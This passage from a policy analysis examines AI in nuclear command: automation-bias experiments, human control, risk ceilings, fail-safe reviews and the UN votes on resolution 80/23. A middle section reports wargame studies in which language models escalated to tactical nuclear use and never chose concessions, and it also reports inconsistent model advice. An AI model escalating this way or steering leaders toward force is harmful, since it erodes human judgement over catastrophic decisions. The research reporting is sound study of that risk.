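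The calculation also assumes peacetime. If a leader believed during a crisis that the chance of an attack that day was 1 in 1,000, a single alarm would raise that chance to about 91%. The leader's prior belief about the enemy would then matter as much as the sensors. If that belief came from intelligence summaries written by the same model, the leader would lose a check that doesn't depend on the sensors.

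### Time: who gets the minutes that AI saves

AI could give a leader more time. On Blair's schedule, warning teams first report their confidence in an attack three minutes after the satellites detect it. A program that did this work in one minute could give the president nine minutes instead of seven. If AI also reduced false alarms, leaders would face fewer rushed decisions.

The leader may not get those minutes. The best evidence comes from conventional war, where AI has saved a great deal of time. Kahn and colleagues describe how 20 people in an American army corps, using a program called the Maven Smart System that helps find targets, performed comparably to a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. In the recent war against Iran, they say, such systems helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period. Commanders apparently used the time saved to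 strike more targets rather than to think longer about each one.

A president facing a possible nuclear attack is in a different position, with one overwhelming decision to make and every reason to use the extra time. But that time could be lost if a rival uses AI to speed up its own forces, or if planners decide that faster warning lets them brief the president later. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams doubts that human control means much if AI leaves so little time for decisions that people have to rely on AI to keep up. Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning, but thinks the dangers of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

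The argument about time is weaker than the one about information because governments can influence whether a leader gets more time to decide, for example by writing procedures that give the leader any time saved. If two alarms rely on the same model, however, the second does less to confirm the first, whatever anyone intends.

### Competence: experiments on automation bias

A person with good information and enough time must still be able to tell when the machine is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this harder. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

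In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. The sample included all five nuclear-weapon states, though only city residents in Russia and China. Participants had seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the suggestion was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

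People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more experience trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. A government that prepares its leaders with a short briefing on AI could therefore make them more likely to accept a wrong answer.

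Military training may help people resist wrong advice from AI. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the other group.

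Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. A separate analysis looked only at trials in which it was wrong and adjusted for differences between the groups. The predicted rates of accepting wrong advice were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. So even the cadets would accept about one wrong suggestion in twelve, although they could see the aircraft and check.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is hard to interpret because it may include rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. The number of trials is close to what the design would produce if every easier round with AI advice counted. If so, a participant who began with the right answer and kept it might count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the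 AI from confidence in one's own answer.

The researchers cannot prove that training caused the difference between the cadets and the public, because the public had answered three years earlier, before ChatGPT was widely used, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The experiment also measured only mistakes that people made by following advice. It did not test whether they would miss a danger because the machine gave no warning.

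The officers in a warning centre probably resemble the cadets, since they train for the job and can examine some of the data. A president or prime minister may be more like the public group, and has no picture to check. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when told that the source was well tested. Giving such a source more weight is sensible if it really is well tested, but nobody can test a nuclear warning model on a real nuclear attack.

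Making the software more reliable doesn't remove the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Operators of a missile-warning system that had been right every day for ten years would learn to trust it, and would still trust it when it failed.

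The Nuclear Threat Initiative identifies a wider gap in competence. Williams writes in her article that the people who build the most advanced AI models generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI. Training either group would help, but the leader needs someone nearby who understands both.

### The power to refuse: what a language model might recommend

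The strongest objection to this argument is that none of the software discussed here would remove a leader's legal power to refuse, so a leader who distrusts it can always wait. But a leader can choose wisely only among the options presented, and refusing is harder when every option on the list involves force. Experiments with language models give some idea of what such a list might contain.

In early work from 2024, Rivera and colleagues had several AI models play invented countries in wargames. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

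In a more elaborate experiment, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a choice with a more aggressive one.

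Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme that the accident rule turned into all-out war.

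GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use 17% of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. Staff who tested the model only without a deadline could easily have concluded that it was cautious.

These results are weaker evidence about real crises than they appear from the headline numbers. The models were playing a game that somebody had to win, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Payne had no human players for comparison. He also seems to count every choice at or above the level of tactical nuclear use, and the higher levels include threats as well as strikes, so in some of the 95% of games, a model may have threatened a strategic attack without firing anything.

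Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used a simpler method and reached a less alarming result. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 questions. They asked eight models each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. They chose nuclear threats more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

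Part of the gap between 95% and 2% comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's games each contained about 31 choices across both sides. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of leading to nuclear use, 47% of games would still include it at least once. The rest could come from the rules of the game, pressure from an opponent or differences between the models.

The most useful finding for a leader's staff is that a model often answers the same question inconsistently. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of the escalation questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. A leader who saw only one answer could not tell that another run might have produced a different one.

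A staff could guard against this by running the model many times and reporting how often its answer changed. But consistent answers aren't necessarily cautious. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

The models' advice also depended on the wording of the question and the country they were advising. Adding two sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike made DeepSeek 8.3 percentage points more likely to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Whoever writes the question can therefore influence the advice before the leader sees it. On average, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines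 and the models sometimes cited them.

A fixed list of options can also hide what the model would otherwise suggest. When the researchers repeated a small sample of questions with "none of the above" added, the models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers. In those answers, they mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. In the options case, the leader might never see those mixtures.

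Jensen and colleagues tested the models only in English, used particular versions that developers will replace, and had no human answers for comparison. Neither experiment included a person who received the advice and had to decide what to do with it. The aircraft experiments tested how people respond to a machine, and the wargames tested what the machine recommends. Nobody has yet tested both together in a realistic nuclear crisis, so the danger that a leader would feel unable to refuse the machine's advice is plausible but unproven.

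Kahn and colleagues, however, cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which might encourage a leader to wait. But institutions can encourage people to act. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile systems wrongly identified friendly aircraft as threats, and three people died. An error in the automated system contributed, but so did the organisation's established practice of defaulting to automatic settings, which had taught operators not to use their power to refuse.

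### A ceiling on the risk of accidental launch

If a human in the loop doesn't guarantee control, governments could measure safety more directly. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose that states agree to keep the risk of accidental launch below a set limit, for example 1 in 10,000,000 a year. Each state could then use any mix of people, older programs and AI that met the limit.

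The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power stations. American regulators once relied mainly on lists of required safety features. After a 1975 study estimated the probability of different reactor accidents, and especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they began to set limits on risk. By 1986 they had adopted the benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. Operators have some freedom in how they meet this benchmark.

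To estimate the risk for a nuclear command system, engineers would draw an event tree. It starts with an error, such as an AI model producing false evidence of an attack, and shows the estimated chance that each safeguard fails to stop it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such an error occurs once in ten years. An automatic check misses 1 in 100 of these errors, staff miss 1 in 100 of those that get past the check, and the leader orders a launch in 1 in 10 of the cases that get past the staff. Multiplying these numbers gives a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 a year, ten times the proposed ceiling.

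The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail for separate reasons. If the staff rely on the same model as the automatic check, they will miss whatever it misses, and the risk rises to 1 in 10,000 a year. An event tree would show this weakness, but a country could keep its promise of a human in the loop with either system.

The method is therefore good at comparing designs and finding weak points, but much less able to prove that a real system meets the ceiling. Reactor engineers have records of how often pumps and valves fail, but there are few comparable records for officers and leaders in a nuclear crisis, and no reactor faces an enemy who studies its safeguards. The historical record is little help either. If the yearly risk were constant, eighty years without an accidental launch would rule out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 1 in 27 a year, which is hundreds of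 thousands of times the ceiling.

Saltini and Pan admit that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find even the lowest achievable risk too high. They argue that trying to quantify it would still be worthwhile because it would expose how little a promise of human control guarantees. It could be difficult because, according to Shanahan, no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

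Saltini and Pan write that without a numerical limit, commitments to a human in the loop are "little more than an illusion of safety." A badly supported number could create the same illusion by seeming more precise than it is. An official who wants to install a new program could choose optimistic estimates until the total falls below the limit.

Human control would still be needed even if the accident rate were low, because a safe machine would not have an elected leader's mandate to decide. Reactor regulators kept some fixed requirements and layers of backup in addition to their numerical limits, and nuclear-weapon states could do the same.

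### Lin's tests for safer uses

Lin avoids a single number and asks governments to judge each use of AI separately. He considers a use less risky when more of these conditions apply:

- Mistakes have minor consequences.
- Companies are developing something similar, so the military can learn from their experience.
- People have enough time to review the result.
- There is a clear way to tell whether the result was right.
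- The rest of the system can work without the AI.
- Something independent of the AI can limit the damage if it fails.

Software that predicts when a truck or missile part will need replacing does well on most of these tests. A model that ranks strike plans during an attack does badly, because a mistake could be catastrophic, nobody has time to review its ranking and there is no agreed right answer. AI used for missile warning falls in between. Everyone would eventually learn whether missiles had been launched, but perhaps too late, and the AI can be removed only if the staff keep practising without it.

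Officials could use Lin's tests now, without inventing probabilities for events that have never happened. The tests also allow uses of AI that strengthen control. Lin suggests, for example, that AI could continuously review information about people with access to nuclear weapons and flag possible problems for a human investigator to examine. Some flags would be wrong, but the investigator would have time to check them.

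The main weakness is that Lin gives no way to weigh the conditions against each other. He says they have no common measure and that officials should consider them together. But a use could meet five of the six and still be unacceptable because a mistake would start a war. Officials can use the tests to show that one use is probably safer than another, but not that either is safe enough. A government would also be judging its own plans. Lin expects little help from international inspection because it is hard to determine what a program is for, so other states would have to trust that government's judgment.

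Lin's broader principles only partly address this. He wants governments to consider AI together with the weapons it supports. They could then reduce the risk by relying less on missiles in silos, without changing the software. But this approach cannot determine whether losing those missiles would create a greater danger.

### Fail-safe reviews

An event tree and Lin's tests require someone to know where AI is used. One purpose of a fail-safe review is to find this out. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes such a review as a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of how well a country's nuclear and related systems prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use.

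Williams wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out such reviews with AI in mind. She argues that reviewers can no longer assume that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central, or that engineers can test new technology adequately. They would also have to examine intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, not just nuclear command.

In *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, remarks delivered at the National Press Club in Washington on 11 September, Shanahan (2026) said the most serious danger may come from AI that shapes what commanders believe, not from AI with authority over the weapons. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also recommends studies in which experts deliberately try to make the systems fail. Disclosure would help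 a leader see when two reports might share the same error, though it would not make either report accurate.

A review would have access to secret systems that outside studies lack. Reviewers could trace the data behind a satellite alarm and a radar alarm to see whether both pass through the same model. They could run an exercise in which that model gives a false warning and see whether the officers notice. They could also check whether a leader can reach someone at the sensor stations in time.

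The reviewers could not prove that they had found every dangerous connection, and an exercise cannot reproduce the fear of a real attack. Their independence would also be limited because they would depend on the government they were examining for access, and it would probably keep most of the results secret. A review also describes the system only as it was on the day of the inspection. An update to a model in an intelligence office could create a new shared fault the following week, and the nuclear staff might not know about the update.

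## Disputes over writing the principle into international texts

A common international text would let states hold one another to the same wording, whereas risk ceilings and fail-safe reviews would mostly leave each government to judge its own command system. All five nuclear-weapon states say that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons, but when the United Nations General Assembly demanded this in December 2025, four voted against the resolution and China abstained.

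### The 2023 declaration and the 2024 blueprint

The United States first tried to spread the wording of the 2022 joint paper through a broader declaration on military AI. Its draft Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, published in February 2023, repeated the paper's clause on human control of nuclear decisions. The revised version it opened for endorsement that November omitted the clause. More than fifty states have endorsed the declaration, including Britain and France but not China or Russia.

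Dropping the clause probably made the declaration easier to endorse. Most of the states that joined have no nuclear weapons, so they have no such decisions to control. Some also dislike any text that treats nuclear use as a "sovereign decision". Without the clause, a state that endorses the declaration promises nothing specific about nuclear weapons.

The clause returned in the Blueprint for Action, which about sixty states endorsed at the Seoul summit in September 2024. The drafters added that it was "without prejudice to the ultimate goal" of a world without nuclear weapons, which made it easier for supporters of abolition to accept. Britain, France and the United States endorsed the blueprint, which also gained the 2022 wording many non-nuclear supporters. China and Russia, which had not backed that wording, did not endorse the blueprint either.

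American support for such texts has since weakened. At the next summit, in February 2026, only about a third of attending countries agreed to a declaration on military AI, and both China and the United States opted out, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Several delegates said tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign.

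### What resolution 80/23 demands

In autumn 2025, Mexico raised the question in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and gives every UN member a vote. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta joined it as main sponsors. All six belong to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which none of the five nuclear-weapon states has joined.

The final text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In the first paragraph, the Assembly "demands" that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology".

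The Assembly's demand covers more than the Lima statement, which is limited to the decision, or the 2022 joint paper, which is limited to critical actions. It applies to the command systems themselves, with no exception for actions that a government considers minor. The word "including" means it also applies to old fixed-rule programs.

But the Assembly's wording is not clearly stricter about any particular action. A person can oversee a system without approving what it does. For example, an engineer might monitor a warning program for faults and have the power to switch it off, while the program sends its reports straight to the president. The Assembly did not define "control" or "oversight", so a government could say this arrangement has both.

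In the second paragraph, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states that have not already done so to publish and carry out policies on human control. These policies should affirm that command systems using AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The Assembly also asks these states to inform other countries about their measures, voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".

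The phrase about initiating decisions does not clearly rule out a machine that acts on a leader's advance order after the leader has died, because the machine could be said to carry out the leader's decision. The first paragraph's demand for human control or oversight is a better argument against such a machine, because nobody may be left to control or oversee it.

In the remaining two paragraphs, the Assembly calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures and puts the subject on its agenda for 2026.

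The resolution is not legally binding, despite the word "demands". Mexico's foreign ministry called it the first of its kind in the Assembly's history, according to SinEmbargo's *La ONU respalda iniciativa de México* (2025). The Assembly cannot prevent AI systems from operating nuclear weapons, though the newspaper describes this as the resolution's purpose.

### How the five voted

The First Committee approved the draft, then called L.56, on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi, Israel and North Korea, while China abstained. The roll call is in the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025).

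On 1 December, the full Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The ninth vote against came from the Central African Republic, according to ORF, an Indian research institute. None of the five changed its position between the two votes.

Delegations can request a separate vote on part of a draft, and the committee voted separately on two paragraphs. One describes the weaknesses of AI, such as malfunctions and misleading output, and passed by 94 votes to 8, with 47 abstentions. The other puts the subject on the 2026 agenda and passed by 101 to 7, with 43 abstentions. Britain, France, Russia and the United States opposed both paragraphs, and China abstained on both.

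The roll call shows that four of the five nuclear-weapon states objected to discussing the subject again at the Assembly a year later. It doesn't show that any state objects to the principle of human control itself, because the committee did not vote separately on that demand.

All 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons of their own abstained on the resolution as a whole, as did Japan and South Korea. But Belgium, Canada and Japan voted for the agenda paragraph, apparently willing to keep discussing a text they could not yet support.

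### The reasons they gave

In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), Britain, France and the United States jointly said that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI applications, and repeated their 2022 commitment to human control and involvement. They did not specify the benefits, but RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, takes them to mean benefits for nuclear command systems.

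The complaint has some basis in the text. The Assembly mentions opportunities for AI only in disarmament, such as verifying that states have given up weapons. It doesn't acknowledge that better software might filter out false alarms or give a leader more time to decide.

Some states outside the five nuclear-weapon states had similar concerns. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text could have better highlighted how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan said it abstained because of the need to balance risks and opportunities.

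However, this objection is a better reason to abstain, as Japan did, than to vote no. It also does little to explain the vote against the agenda paragraph, since further debate would have given the three governments a chance to argue for the missing benefits. The United States separately complained about the committee's workload and wanted states to bring back their regular nuclear resolutions every two or three years instead of annually. That might explain its vote on the agenda paragraph, although this resolution was new.

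The joint explanation also provides some evidence about American policy. In October 2025, the Trump administration was still promising human control over "all actions critical to" informing and executing nuclear decisions. Seven months later, it left those words out of its national report. Either the policy changed, or the administration accepts more precise wording in joint statements with its allies than in its own documents.

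According to RSIS, Russia objected instead that a debate in the Assembly was premature because the nuclear-weapon states had not yet discussed the matter among themselves. This objection has some merit, since only those states know how their command systems work, and a rule written without them might forbid something harmless or miss something dangerous. But Russia's position would also let them decide when other countries may raise the subject, by not discussing it themselves, even though an accidental nuclear war would harm those countries too.

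China's reasons are less clear. RSIS reports only that they were similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states. Since Russia and the three Western states gave different reasons, this could mean that China wanted more in the text about the benefits of AI, that it wanted the nuclear-weapon states to talk first, or both. In the preamble, the Assembly took note of the Lima statement and urged other states to make similar declarations, so a vote against the text would have been awkward for China, although the United States voted no despite the same passage.

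Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, also abstained. According to RSIS, Pakistan argued that the text left out risks beyond the command systems and did not account for differences in how nuclear-armed states manage those systems and disclose information about them.

Mexico had already revised the draft to win over doubters. The changes may have gained votes from other states, but they gained none from the five nuclear-weapon states. Switzerland praised Mexico for making the text more focused and balanced. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition on disarmament, and complained that the nuclear-weapon states had "still elected to turn their back".

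### Mexico's initiative in 2026

Mexico was still promoting the initiative a year later. La Razón's *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (2026) quotes Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, as saying in November that AI must never make the decision to use weapons of mass destruction and that humans must always be involved in it. His summary covers only that decision, which makes it narrower than resolution 80/23, but it adds chemical and biological weapons. He did not mention a new vote, so it is unclear from his remarks whether the Assembly adopted a second resolution that autumn.

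The UN Institute for Disarmament Research has begun work on undefined terms. It announced a common lexicon and a permanent forum with Switzerland and Pakistan in October 2026, according to El Heraldo de Saltillo's *La ONU advierte sobre el riesgo de una “guerra dirigida por máquinas”* (2026). The institute's director, Robin Geiss, warned that the room for human judgement was shrinking "even in the nuclear domain". A lexicon could show where governments use the same term differently, but it cannot make them agree on a meaning.

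Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reports that in early December the parties to the prohibition treaty also asked all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. The nuclear powers did not attend the meeting. Support for the principle thus extends well beyond the states that have the weapons, but the appeal brought the five no closer to a common text.

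### The 2026 Review Conference

Mexico's resolution needed only a majority to pass. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference, which met in New York in April and May 2026, works by consensus, so a single state can keep a sentence out of the final document.

The first draft of that document contained wording on human control of nuclear weapons. Russia objected that the wording was unnecessary, and the later text omitted it. Accounts differ on whether Russia was the only state to object.

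France and the United States had included similar commitments in their national reports to the same conference, and Britain had joined them in making the same promise in 2022. All three had little reason to oppose the draft if it stayed close to their wording.

China's position is less clear. It had abstained on resolution 80/23. In Lima it had accepted human control over the decision itself, but it had never promised human control over informing or executing a decision. If the draft covered those stages, China may have been content to let Russia object, though that would not make China an objector. It is therefore reasonable to say that Russia blocked the wording, but not to assume that the other four would all have accepted it.

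The consensus rule makes the question difficult to settle. Once one delegation has rejected a sentence, others that dislike it can stay silent and avoid the embarrassment of opposing human control in public.

Russia argued that the wording was unnecessary. It had just made its own promise in its national report, and a state may see no point in repeating itself. But a redundant sentence should also be easy to accept. Russia would have had more reason to refuse if it expected other states to interpret the sentence and ask how it applied to systems such as Perimeter. This motive is speculative, but it would be consistent with Russia's earlier complaints about undefined terms.

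The dispute had little practical effect. The conference ended in May without a consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026), so states would not have adopted the sentence even if Russia had accepted it.

### Talks among the five and between Washington and Beijing

Russia's demand that the nuclear-weapon states talk first is less persuasive because a US official had already suggested it. In May 2024, Paul Dean, a senior arms control official at the US State Department, invited China and Russia to match the promise that Britain, France and the United States had made. He said that such a statement would be very welcome "in a P5 context", meaning from all five together, according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*.

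The five already had a forum for this, since their officials have met occasionally since 2009 to discuss nuclear issues, but they have not issued a joint statement on human control. Six months after Dean's invitation, China made its promise with only the United States. Russia did not make one until 2026, in its own national report.

Talks between two governments have achieved more, although the Lima sentence is narrow. After Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in September 2026, China made a broader statement about human control of AI, but it doesn't mention nuclear weapons or specify what a person has to control.

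The two governments also published different accounts of what they had agreed at that meeting. The United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and said that both sides had accepted the term. China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". This minor disagreement over a title suggests that agreeing on what "control" means might take a long time. The next exchange was due by November 2026, and it is unclear whether it took place.

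Unofficial talks can go into more detail because nothing the participants say binds their governments. Experts in a dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have proposed red lines for military AI and a shared definition of human control.

A red line forbids a particular act. For instance, the two countries could agree that no machine may send a nuclear launch order unless a person has approved it at the time. They would not have to decide how much information or time that person needs. The ban would rule out the machine in the advance-order case but would not affect software that reports an attack or ranks the options.

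A shared definition could cover those cases too, but it would be much harder to negotiate. If it required the leader to have a source of warning that did not depend on the same AI model, each government would have to decide whether its own system met that standard, and the other government would have no way to check. A government whose system fell short might have to change it.

For this reason, a red line against letting a machine send the order is the more realistic first agreement. But it would be less useful, because hardly anyone proposes to let a machine do that, and states see the most value in AI software that informs a leader.

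### Why states resist a principle they accept

The table compares the main international texts.

| Text | What humans must control | Position of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Joint paper, July 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision | Britain, France and the United States wrote it |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | No nuclear clause | Britain, France and the United States endorsed it |
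| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision | Britain, France and the United States endorsed it |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | China and the United States agreed it |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command systems | Four voted against; China abstained |
| Review Conference draft, 2026 | Human control of nuclear weapons | Russia objected; accounts differ on whether others did |

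Secrecy explains part of the resistance. To show that a person really controls a warning program, a government would have to describe the program and the person's place in the process, which might help an enemy attack the system. No one has asked for that much detail. The Assembly made reporting voluntary and allowed governments to withhold anything that would harm national security. All five states have published a one-sentence statement of the principle, which reveals no secrets. Secrecy is therefore a weak reason to vote against resolution 80/23, though it is a good reason to resist inspections or detailed rules.

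Hostility to disarmament language is also a weaker explanation than it seems. The sponsors all want a ban on nuclear weapons, and the resolution opens by calling total elimination "the only absolute guarantee" against their use. But the five states accepted the same idea in the final document of the 2010 Review Conference, and the blueprint that Britain, France and the United States endorsed in 2024 also mentions a world without nuclear weapons.

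The joint explanation of vote is even better evidence. In it, the three governments objected to four other drafts for referring to the prohibition treaty, but did not raise this objection to Mexico's draft, which does not mention the treaty. Governments don't always give their real reasons, though these three were willing to state this one when it applied.

The vagueness of the terms is a more serious problem. Russia had already argued that states should not put undefined phrases into agreements, and Switzerland said that Mexico's text did not take account of what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons. RSIS lists the meaning of "control" and "oversight" among the open questions. But Russia voted against the paragraph that would have continued the discussion and given states a chance to define the terms. Britain, France and the United States did not object to the vagueness of the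 Assembly's phrase, and responded by repeating their own undefined phrase.

The United States also objects to UN involvement in AI. In 2025 it voted against a separate resolution on military AI as well, having supported a similar one the year before. Bjertén and Varella report in *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (2025) that the US warned the text could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025), Klare links the American votes to President Trump's aim of dominance in AI.

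That helps explain the American position but not the British or French one. Britain and France did not vote against the general resolution on military AI but joined the United States in opposing the nuclear one, so their objection must have had more to do with nuclear weapons than with the UN's role in governing AI.

A wish to keep options open fits the votes best. Each of the five has accepted only wording that it wrote itself, negotiated with a few others or helped to shape. A government can revise its own promise, as the United States did in its 2026 national report, but it cannot revise a General Assembly resolution alone, and other states can cite the resolution against it for years. RSIS thinks the nuclear-weapon states wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding text can create. In their joint explanation, Britain, France and the United States also denied that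 the prohibition treaty contributes to customary international law, which suggests that they pay attention to how political texts might gain legal force.

No government has admitted to this motive, and it is hard to disprove because almost any refusal would fit it. Even if it is real, it doesn't mean that any of the five plans to let a machine decide on nuclear war. They may want to keep much more ordinary options open, such as using machine learning in early warning without having to defend each program to other countries.

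Mexico could test this explanation by proposing a General Assembly resolution that contains the exact sentence from the 2022 joint paper and a paragraph on the benefits of AI. Britain, France and the United States would then have to support their own promise or explain why it does not belong in a UN resolution. China and Russia would have to decide whether to accept human control over informing and executing a decision, which neither has explicitly promised.
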